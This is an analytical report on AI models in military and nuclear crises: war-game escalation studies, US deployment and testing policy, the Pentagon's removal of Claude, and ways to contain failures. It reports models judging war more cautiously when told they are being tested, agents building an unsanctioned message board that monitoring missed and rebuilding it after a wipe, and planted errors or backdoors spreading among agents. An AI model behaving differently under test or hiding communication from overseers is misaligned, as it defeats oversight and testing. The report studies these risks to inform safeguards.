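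Comparisons within the experiment are more useful, because the rules stayed the same. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline but won 75 percent of those with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. A buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it restrained.

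The result also depended on which models played each other. In a scenario about defending an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic attack, and their game ended after 16 turns. In the aircraft example, too, whether A's rule was safe depended on B's. An armed force could test its own model thoroughly and still not know how a crisis with a rival's model would develop.

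The models also made wrong predictions about each other. After GPT-5.2 had made threats without carrying them out, Gemini predicted that it would show restraint on the last turn of one game. GPT-5.2 instead chose a wider nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Overall, opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves.

### Tests with more models and more questions

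Later in 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues used single questions instead of a game in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. They chose actual use in at most 1.9 percent.

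Repetition explains part of the apparent contradiction between that finding and Payne's results. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and the difference between the models.

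When a model is used as an adviser, its inconsistency may matter more than its average answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. The models also chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, and the researchers did not ask experts the same questions.

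The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model escalates. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested three Claude models in scenarios where their side was evenly matched or dominant. The models launched nuclear strikes in 52 of 180 runs in English, but in only 5 of 180 in Japanese. When its side was desperate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs even in Japanese. Using Japanese did not reduce launches by Gemini 3 Flash, so translating the prompt is not a dependable safeguard.

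Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and every model's own average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 models afterward.

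This does not prove that the models were deceiving anyone, since the extra sentence may simply have indicated which values to consider. But if a model recognises a safety test without being told, it could look more cautious in the test than it will be in use.

### Models as players and models as advisers

In most of these experiments, a model played the leader and made the final choice. In the tests by Lamparth and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues, it only gave recommendations, but no official had to decide whether to follow them. In a real government, a model would more likely write a summary or a list of options for an officer, who would brief a minister, who might ask for something else. A leader could reject the advice of a model that plays aggressively in a game. But if the model lists a nuclear threat as an option, officials may spend an hour discussing something they would not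 otherwise have considered. Automation bias could also give the model's recommendation extra weight.

War games can show how a model's advice changes with the deadline, the opponent or the wording, and can reveal faults that a buyer would want to know about before using the model. They can't show how likely a war is, because that depends on what people do with the advice.

A better experiment would give some teams of officials an AI adviser and others only human staff, then put them all through the same crisis. Lamparth and colleagues had suitable human teams but compared them with models acting in their place. Jensen and colleagues recommend research on people and models working together, but their benchmark does not test this. Two teams with different AI advisers would also have to play against each other, because the danger comes from how the two sides interact.

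### The sceptics' case

The AI Frontiers essay gives the fullest argument that AI will not decide to start a nuclear war. Political leaders do not want to give up the most important decision they could make. A democratic leader who proposed doing so would face a public that does not trust AI, and an authoritarian leader would be even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a launch.

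Armed forces also have less need for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, where they use it to repeatedly find moving targets, strike them and check the damage. Most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. There is also no data from past nuclear wars to train a model on. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is encouraging, though a secret nuclear project might not appear in published requests.

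The Iran war also offers some support. AI Frontiers reports that all parties used AI, that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and that nothing linked the decision to go to war to the fears about AI. This is evidence that heavy use of AI does not automatically lead to nuclear escalation, but it is a weak test of a crisis between nuclear rivals because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

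Past crises also depended on human choices. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre for the research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts that protocol required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov to report the attack, but he decided not to. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and the alarm was false.

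Petrov's decision shows that a person can overrule a machine at the critical moment. But a false alarm accompanied by apparently separate reports of troop movements and unusual radio traffic would be harder to doubt than five missiles on a screen. Time to reconsider also mattered in the Cuban Missile Crisis. AI Frontiers notes that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options early in that crisis and later discarded them.

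AI could make a crisis safer. Lonergan argues that deterrence is more likely to fail when states are uncertain about each other, so better information about a rival's forces and intentions could prevent a war. If software showed that a suspicious troop movement was an annual exercise, neither side would need to respond. Lonergan adds that this depends on reliable models and unbiased data.

She also describes the opposite argument by Edward Geist, who thinks AI could help states hide and deceive. If neither side could be sure of finding all of the other's nuclear weapons, neither could expect to destroy them all in a first strike, and both would be deterred.

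These two arguments for stability are compatible only if AI reveals what a rival intends but not where its missiles are, and it could just as easily do the reverse. For example, software may find a launcher in satellite images while the order that would explain why the launcher moved stays secret. A government would then be more likely to succeed in destroying its rival's missiles, without having any more reason to believe that the rival was peaceful.

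### What divides the two sides

Few people on either side of the debate expect a language model to launch a nuclear weapon on its own. AI Frontiers argues that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war by encouraging arms races, miscalculation and haste. The two sides mainly disagree about how far a human making the final decision can correct earlier errors.

The sceptics are probably right that a leader with independent information and time to think will notice a bad recommendation or refuse to act on it. But if every briefing has passed through the same models, the leader may decide freely but on false information, like an officer who approves a target from an outdated record.

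There is also disagreement over how leaders would use faster analysis. It could give them more time to consult advisers and contact the rival government, or each government could use it to act sooner because it expects its rival to do the same. Simulations so far have not tested this because the models in them did not have to choose between acting early and waiting for more information.

Much would also depend on how many rounds pass before a leader gets involved. In the example of the two air forces, a leader who hears about the build-up after two rounds would have to explain 14 aircraft to the other side. After twenty rounds, the leader would have to explain 383, and the rival would have nearly as many ready.

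## Testing and withdrawing a model used in many systems

A government that stops trusting an AI model during a crisis can order its forces to switch the model off. The order works only if staff know which systems use the model and can do their jobs without it. An armed force can lose practical control over its models even if every model behaves as intended. The models may change faster than anyone can test them, or so much work may depend on one model that removing it seems more dangerous than keeping it.

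### The arithmetic of testing

Interaction failures appear only when systems run together, so testers have to check combinations as well as single systems. The number of pairs among n systems is n(n − 1)/2, which grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems have 45 pairs, and fifty have 1,225.

If the systems run on separate programs, an update to one of them reopens only a small part of this work. When one of fifty systems changes, testers repeat its own test and the tests of the 49 pairs it belongs to. An update to a model that all fifty share changes every system at once, and puts every earlier result in doubt:

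| Systems | Pairs | Tests to repeat after an update to one separate program | Tests to repeat after an update to a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 | 1,275 |

If a team can run one test a day, 43 teams would have to work every day for a month to repeat the 1,275 tests. Having several suppliers greatly increases the number of tests. If each of the fifty systems can run on any of eight models, each pair of systems has 64 possible combinations of models, so testing every pair in every combination would take 78,400 tests.

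Fifty systems form 1,225 pairs, but many systems never exchange data. If only a tenth of the pairs do, testers would have about 120 to check. Software can also put thousands of standard questions to a new model overnight, which is far more tests than live missile firing allows. But automated tests find only the kinds of failure that their designers thought to include, and testing pairs can miss failures that involve three or more systems. The F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, for example, involved two Patriot batteries and a command centre. Testing every group of three among fifty systems would mean checking 19,600 groups.

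A missile is simpler to certify than a general-purpose AI model. Engineers freeze the design, fire a sample under different conditions and approve the missile for stated uses. Later copies closely resemble the tested ones, so the results stay valid for years. If the manufacturer changes the fuse, testers can concentrate on the parts it affects. Modern weapons also contain software that needs updates, as the Patriot did, but the software's makers can list the lines they changed. When a developer retrains a language model, numbers throughout the model may change, and nobody can say in advance which answers will be different. Kane and Chaudhry therefore consider the traditional approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for generative AI.

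An armed force could avoid the problem by keeping one version of a model for years and testing it thoroughly, but it would have to accept that version's faults and increasingly outdated knowledge. American policy instead requires replacing models with newer versions frequently.

### US policy on speed and testing

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that orders officials to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. The strategy makes this a main criterion for buying models. A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must also eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, but the wording doesn't make clear whether testing itself counts as a blocker or only parts of it do.

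Hegseth wants speed mainly because he sees military AI as a race. He thinks commercial models improve so quickly that forces using one that is months old are at a disadvantage. He accepts that moving fast brings risks, but writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it). The strategy still calls for testing, through continuous experiments in the field with feedback from users within days instead of years.

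Field experiments suit tasks in which users quickly see mistakes, such as filling in a travel form. They are much less suitable for targeting, because staff may not learn that a target was wrong until after the strike, if at all. The strategy also orders officials to measure how fast they deploy models, how much staff use them and how they affect missions, but it doesn't mention error rates.

President Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It gives more space to reliability. One of its four "pillars", assurance, requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and agencies to test them. The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, had until 3 October to submit standard test methods. The methods may never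 become public, because the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate". It also calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum makes no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. That is slightly too harsh, since the memorandum does say who must write the test methods. But test methods are of little use without people to apply them, and their criticism seems right about staffing. They report that the Pentagon admitted more AI vendors to its most secret networks without adding evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match. They also attribute the 30-day rule for new models to the memorandum, which says only "without delay". The 30-day limit comes from the January strategy.

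The strategy named seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil and the Agent Network, and required first demonstrations within six months, by 9 July. The department missed that deadline and, according to Kane and Chaudhry, had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. The demonstrations were supposed to show that small teams could adapt the technology quickly under nearly operational conditions. This is the strategy's alternative to slower testing, and so far there is no public evidence that it works. The missed deadline doesn't prove that the tools work badly, and the delay could be a sign of caution.

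### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best public test of whether a large military can withdraw a model it already relies on. The dispute was about who sets the limits on a model's use, and malfunction was not one of the Pentagon's main reasons for the removal.

Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for national security work, but its contracts excluded two uses, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading developers to allow use for "all lawful purposes". The January strategy required similar language in every contract for AI services within 180 days. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused.

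On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. According to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), he allowed six months to switch to another provider and said that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

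The Pentagon's case rested mainly on Anthropic's control over Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeals court opinion, describes a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. Michael pointed out that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and weights (parameters), and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Commanders cannot plan around a tool if they expect it to fail whenever its maker disapproves of a mission.

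Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", and that the episode seemed to be a misunderstanding. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Amodei argued that the government usually reserves the supply-chain law for foreign adversaries. The company had also stated its limits openly in a contract, which is very different from secretly sabotaging a product, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.

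Later events give Anthropic some support. Claude stayed in service for months after the ban, including during a war, and none of the accounts of the dispute describes Anthropic interrupting it. This only partly answers the Pentagon, which also worried about how Anthropic might train later versions.

### How long the removal took

The air campaign against Iran began the day after the ban. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that American forces used Claude in the campaign. Hegseth's order included the six-month handover, so this use did not break the order, but it shows that the Pentagon wasn't ready to stop using the model immediately.

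| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump bans Anthropic's products | 0 |
| 28 February | Iran campaign begins | 1 |
| 6 March | Pentagon orders removal within 180 days | 7 |
| 17 March | AI chief says replacement in Iran operations is over a month from starting | 18 |
| 1 May | Pentagon admits more vendors to its most secret networks | 63 |
| 2 September | The 180 days run out | 187 |
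| 10 September | Michael says about 90 percent of the work has moved | 195 |
| 5 October | BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 220 |

Removing Claude completely took about seven months, which appears from the dates to be about five weeks longer than the order allowed. The South Korean outlet iNews24, relaying the BBC's report, puts the delay at about two months and explains that Claude was built into several systems.

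Maven had switched models months before September, although Michael gave no exact date. The replacement probably began no earlier than mid-April, because Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that it would take more than a month to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). The campaign had reached 13,000 strikes by 6 April, its 38th day. If Stanley's estimate was right, those strikes came before the replacement began.

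A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model was "simple", but staff had to disconnect Claude from each tool separately, and the replacements had to pass security reviews before they could run on classified networks. Lauren Kahn of CSET, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

Kahn also described a less visible problem with switching models. People who use a model for months learn which questions it handles badly and which answers they need to check. After a switch, they may keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Kahn expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias during this period, and the heaviest users had the most to relearn.

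The Pentagon has not published the cost of the removal. Relearning alone could be expensive. If, to use invented numbers, 20,000 people each needed ten hours to get used to a new model, they would spend 200,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person. A model's contract price or installation time can therefore be a poor guide to the cost of replacing it.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the department had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as "open-weight" models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). People who build applications on Palantir's software can choose among these models.

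Sources differ on how many vendors the Pentagon now allows on its most secret networks. Kane and Chaudhry write that the number rose from one to eight on 1 May, but the Breaking Defense report they cite lists seven firms. They may have added those seven to the existing vendor. If so, the eighth was Anthropic, and only the other seven were expected to remain on those networks.

### The court rulings and control over updates

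Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because the government had used two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) noted that the ban covered contractors' business with Anthropic "even if unrelated to the military", and called the government's supporting record "slim". Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the judge found the designation was "unlawful retaliation". But the ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

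The appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the other designation, which rests on a broader law from 2018. In April the court refused to suspend that designation while the case continued, weighing one company's financial losses against judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted by MeriTalk. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the decision lets the department continue removing Claude and keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' defence work.

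The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that its motives did not matter. Under the 2018 law, a supplier can be a risk if it might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority also dismissed the point about the kill switch, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

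On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

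The majority's argument about new versions applies to every AI supplier. A force that needs the latest model has to accept whatever its developer changed in training, whether or not the two are on good terms. A new supplier may also want limits. According to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI announced within hours of the ban that it had an agreement to replace Anthropic, said it had sought similar protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and later had to amend the terms.

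Memorandum 11 requires agencies to use contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" a system that military forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Fudan University relays an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that links this clause directly to the Anthropic dispute. The clause would help if a supplier cut off its service during an operation.

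It does less about routine updates. A new version of a model is surely a material modification, so an official has to approve it, and under the January strategy the forces should have it within 30 days. The official can refuse, but can't make an informed choice unless the tests show how the new version differs from the old one. If testers have covered only 100 of the 1,275 combinations in the earlier example, an official who approves the update does so without knowing most of its effects.

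Open-weight models give the government more control, because a supplier cannot withdraw or alter a copy that runs on the government's own computers. But the government still has to rely on a supplier for the next version or train one itself.

### Dependence and the ability to switch

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, and the months after the ban support his view. Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the classified networks. The defence secretary considered its maker, Anthropic, a security risk, and the government told the courts that the danger was too urgent to give the company advance notice. Yet the forces kept using Claude because they had no replacement ready. Removing it gradually may still have been the sensible choice, since taking away a familiar tool at the start of a war is also risky.

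The Pentagon did, however, replace the model inside its main targeting platform within months, and Sankar said that this had no operational impact. The switch was possible partly because Claude was a separate layer on top of other programs. Under the January strategy, programme managers must now buy systems designed this way, with replaceable parts, and obtain enough documentation for another company to install a new part without the original contractor's help.

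Sankar's claim warrants some caution, partly because Palantir sells the ability to switch models. He said in the same interview that this feature was driving the company's commercial growth. Neither he nor Michael gave error rates for Maven before and after the change. If the replacements made slightly more mistakes, or different ones, users might not have noticed.

The conditions were also favourable. Claude still worked, so staff could move one system at a time, and rival companies sold models of similar quality. Most importantly, nobody had to stop using Claude on a particular day. If engineers had found a backdoor in it on 28 February, the Pentagon would have had to choose between a compromised model and several weeks without any language model in Maven. Forecast International thinks Maven could have run without Claude, with more manual steps, so the campaign would probably have continued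 more slowly.

The evidence therefore suggests that the United States can replace a model in months, but there is little evidence on whether it could do so in days. A sudden switch should be easier now than it was in February, because several vendors are on the classified networks. How much easier depends on whether staff have already tested the alternatives in each system, which again raises the problem of testing 64 combinations for every pair.

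The military may also change suppliers more often. Memorandum 11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against its policies. It allows exceptions of up to a year for relationships that national security requires, and lists "operational imperatives" among the acceptable reasons. The White House evidently expects the armed forces to sometimes depend too heavily on a supplier to drop it immediately.

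### Loss of manual skills

Switching to another model is harder if all the available models are unusable at once, for example because the platform or data centre that runs them is down. Staff would then have to work by hand, and their ability to do so may be shrinking.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If the 50 worked ten eight-hour days, that is 4,000 hours of work reduced to four. Palantir has an interest in a striking number, and he did not explain what the four hours include. But even if the true saving were ten times smaller, the work would be hard to replace if the software failed. The old method took 500 working days in total, so a headquarters that lost its software and needed the same plan by the next day would have to find hundreds of trained planners.

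Planners who can work without the software become scarcer over time. Suppose a third of a planning staff leaves each year and the newcomers learn to plan only with the software. After three years, 30 percent of the staff would have experience planning by hand, and after five years 13 percent. The loss would be hard to notice, because the plans would stay as good or improve as long as the software worked.

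Some current policies speed this up. An official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. The rule was meant to make people learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but it also means that nobody on the team practises finishing the work without AI. Under the January strategy, any exercise that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems will face a review that could change its funding. The most direct way to find out whether a headquarters can still work without its models would be an exercise in which it does so for two days, but under the strategy the organisers might have to defend the exercise's budget.

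Small Wars Journal's *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link* (2026) argues that this kind of dependence grows through convenience rather than by decision. Staff adopt a tool to draft or summarise, temporary permissions become standard practice, and eventually nobody considers that the tool could be taken away. The essay does not measure this dependence. GenAI.mil's user numbers do not measure it either, because they count everyone who logs in, whether or not they could still work without it. Claude's removal also left it unmeasured, since nearly everyone who lost Claude was given another model.

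## Containing failures, and whether AI lowers risk on balance

An armed force that cannot rule out faults in a shared model can still limit how far they spread. Every way of doing this costs money or reduces speed or performance, so the force also has to consider how much harm AI would prevent without these limits.

### Separate networks and data

Cutting links between systems reduces the spread of failures. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), researchers planted an error in groups of agents running on xAI's Grok 4.3 and varied the number of links between agents. On average, a third of the agents exposed to the error adopted it, however many links there were. More links exposed more agents, so the average number that adopted the error in the first step rose from 0.67 with two links per agent to 1.67 with five.

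Separate data sources protect against a single cause making several systems fail at once. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four incidents in which nuclear warning systems malfunctioned or misread harmless events. In three of them, officials decided not to respond after satellites showed no sign of an attack.

But links that look separate may share a weak point. In the early 1960s, Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, lost contact with NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the several supposedly independent lines between them all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews started their engines. A bomber already flying near the Thule warning station then radioed the station and reported that there was no attack.

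The main drawback of separation is that it also stops corrections from spreading. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site, for example, sat in a system with no connection to the target database. A force could instead keep its systems connected but bring in outside evidence at a few points. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to one carefully chosen agent in each group, which raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and used 16 percent more tokens. They did not plant errors in that test, so it shows that adding separate evidence can take little extra computation, but not that it stops a cascade.

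### Source records

A source record stays attached to a claim and shows who made the claim, when, and on what evidence. It can stop an error from spreading and reveal that two apparent confirmations are copies of one report.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested six common software frameworks for linking agents. In five of them, a planted falsehood eventually reached every agent, even where some agents had the job of reviewing the others. The researchers then added a layer that split each message into single claims, compared them with claims it had already confirmed, and blocked any contradictions. These are the results for one framework when the falsehood looked like company policy:

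| Defence | Results free of the falsehood | Results free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source records, with every uncertain claim checked | 95% | 89% | 49,600 |
| Source records, with uncertain claims only labelled | 85% | 79% | 16,000 |
| Agents review their own work | 5% | 5% | 9,300 |
| A filter screens whole messages | 37% | 1% | 14,300 |

Full checking used three times as much computing as labelling and produced ten more usable results per hundred tasks. The filter kept out some falsehoods mainly by preventing the agents from finishing their work.

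The full checks compared claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built, which military staff often lack. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), errors in seven-stage chains spread about 5.5 times less far when the model directing the work also received a trustworthy earlier value. The paper attributes most of that improvement to the trusted value and little to the model's ability to spot errors.

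A force with limited computing power should probably check its most connected systems first. In two of the frameworks that *From Spark to Fire* tested, an error planted in the coordinating agent reached all the others, but one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 10 to 16 percent. For the US military, that would mean starting with Maven's common data. Even so, a record helps only if people act on it. The target databases used before the Minab strike did contain warnings that information was out of date.

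### Limits on the rate of automated action

A rate limit reduces the damage that software can do before someone notices a fault. If an agent wrongly changes 600 records an hour and staff notice after 30 minutes, they have 300 to repair. With a limit of 60 an hour, they have 30. Rate limits are especially useful against interaction failures, because people need time to see the pattern.

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting the number of agents, the resources they use and the workload of each human reviewer. When reviewers reach their limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or wait for more staff. At half an hour per target, five reviewers on duty at all times could approve 240 targets a day, so a commander who wanted 1,000 would have to find more reviewers or accept fewer strikes.

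A badly designed limit can fail when it is most needed. The selling program in the 2010 stock market crash limited its sales to a share of trading volume, but volume rose during the crash, so the limit rose too. A military rule that let software propose 10 percent of all detected objects as targets would have the same weakness, because a faulty detector that reported too many objects would also raise the number of targets the software could propose.

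### Automatic halts

An automatic halt stops software when an alarm goes off, much as the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds in 2010. It can contain both propagation and interaction failures, but designers have to decide how much to stop.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, compared several answers in a smart-home system. A planning agent produced a schedule containing an error, and an assistant read it and began sending wrong commands to a lamp. Another agent controlled two other devices without using the schedule. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work:

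| Response to the alarm | Wrong lamp commands afterwards | Correct commands from the unaffected agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 |
| Stop only work that used the schedule (Airlock) | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule had no effect because the assistant had already read it. Airlock traced the error through a log of what each agent had read, so it depends on having such records. Stopping the whole team worked just as well in this test, but across the wider set of tests, Airlock preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more of the healthy work than the other methods that blocked every faulty action.

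Zhan and colleagues assume that an alarm has already identified the source and that the agents are not trying to evade control. Either assumption could fail in practice. They report that when OpenAI's agents set up their unsanctioned message board in July 2026, monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance was not apparent and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the shared storage, but newly started agents built another board within two days.

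False alarms are the main drawback of automatic halts, since each one stops useful work, possibly during a battle. An enemy who learned what triggers a halt could also cause one deliberately. A force might therefore accept automatic halts for changes to a target list but not for a missile-warning system.

### Fallback procedures

Staff who can work without a model protect against common-cause failures, because the model's faults do not affect them. They have to use this ability to keep it, so Reid and colleagues suggest leaving a share of decisions to people.

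Judging from Palantir's figures, planning a strike by hand takes about four hours. A headquarters that planned 5 percent of 1,000 strikes this way would spend 200 hours on them. That is manageable in a training year but would be hard to justify during a war, when commanders want every planner to work as fast as possible.

CSET recommends reserving some questions for human judgement, such as what an opponent intends, and considering a complete ban on AI in some areas. It warns that technical fixes for AI's weaknesses tend to reduce performance and may solve one problem while making another worse.

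### Staged release

Releasing a new model in stages limits common-cause failures, and CrowdStrike's faulty update shows what can happen otherwise.

Suppose that a new model makes a serious mistake once in 20,000 answers, each user asks it ten questions a day, staff recognise one such mistake in four, and withdrawing the model then takes a day. On average, the model will have made four serious mistakes by the time staff recognise one. If 100,000 people receive the model at once, staff recognise a mistake within about two hours, but the total reaches 54 by the time the model is withdrawn. If only 1,000 people receive it, the total is between four and five, but recognising a mistake and withdrawing the model takes about nine days.

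Nine days is a large part of the 30 that American policy allows for bringing new models into service. The delay also prolongs exposure to any faults in the old model that the new one corrects. A staged release would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger an enemy was saving for a war.

### Safeguards that add risk

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. An extra component may cause a failure that disables all the others. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch a mistake, which Sagan calls "social shirking". An organisation that feels safer may also take bigger risks.

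Sagan uses jet engines to explain the danger of extra components. A spare engine can keep an aircraft flying, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing on a flight, and the aircraft can fly on one, the chance of a crash is 1 percent with one engine, 0.8 percent with two, and 1.2 percent with three.

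A late addition to the design of the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan caused a partial meltdown in October 1966. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that engineers had put metal guides below the core to spread out molten fuel in an accident. The liners of two guides came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel elements partly melted.

A similar mistake caused a false nuclear alarm in June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message to show that the line was working. The message contained the number of incoming missiles, which was normally zero. On 3 June a chip that cost less than 50 cents began putting twos into the message. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines, although the satellites and radars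 showed no attack. The alert lasted more than half an hour. The false alarm happened again three days later, after engineers had set out to reproduce the fault. If the message had contained a fixed code instead of a missile count, the same chip would only have made the line look faulty.

Safeguards for AI could fail in similar ways. If every function relied on one system of source records, an error in it would spread to all of them. Reviewers may check less carefully when they know software has already checked the same work, and a commander with a reliable way to halt the AI may feel safe connecting more functions. Norman (2004) adds in *With safety and security, more can be less* that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open a locked door.

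Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied that Sagan's argument depends heavily on its assumptions. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), he examined a model in which one guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. If each additional guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value, six guards together are about 91 percent effective. Ghaffarzadegan later found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses in a simulation, described in *How a System Backfires* (2008).

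Bunn concluded that only data could show when extra guards stop helping, and that mock attacks on nuclear sites could provide some of that data. An armed force could likewise run one of its exercises with and without a new AI safeguard, and keep the safeguard only if it helped.

### The case for embedding AI widely

The people on a real military staff can also all miss the same error, though objections to military AI often compare it with an ideal staff. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft without catching the switches that were apparently installed upside down and caused its 2004 crash. The reviews before the Belgrade bombing failed in the same way.

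Older procedures can also spread errors very quickly. During the false alarm of November 1979, which did not involve AI, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting roughly 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. According to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brzezinski learned in a third call, one minute before he planned to telephone Carter, that other warning systems showed no launches.

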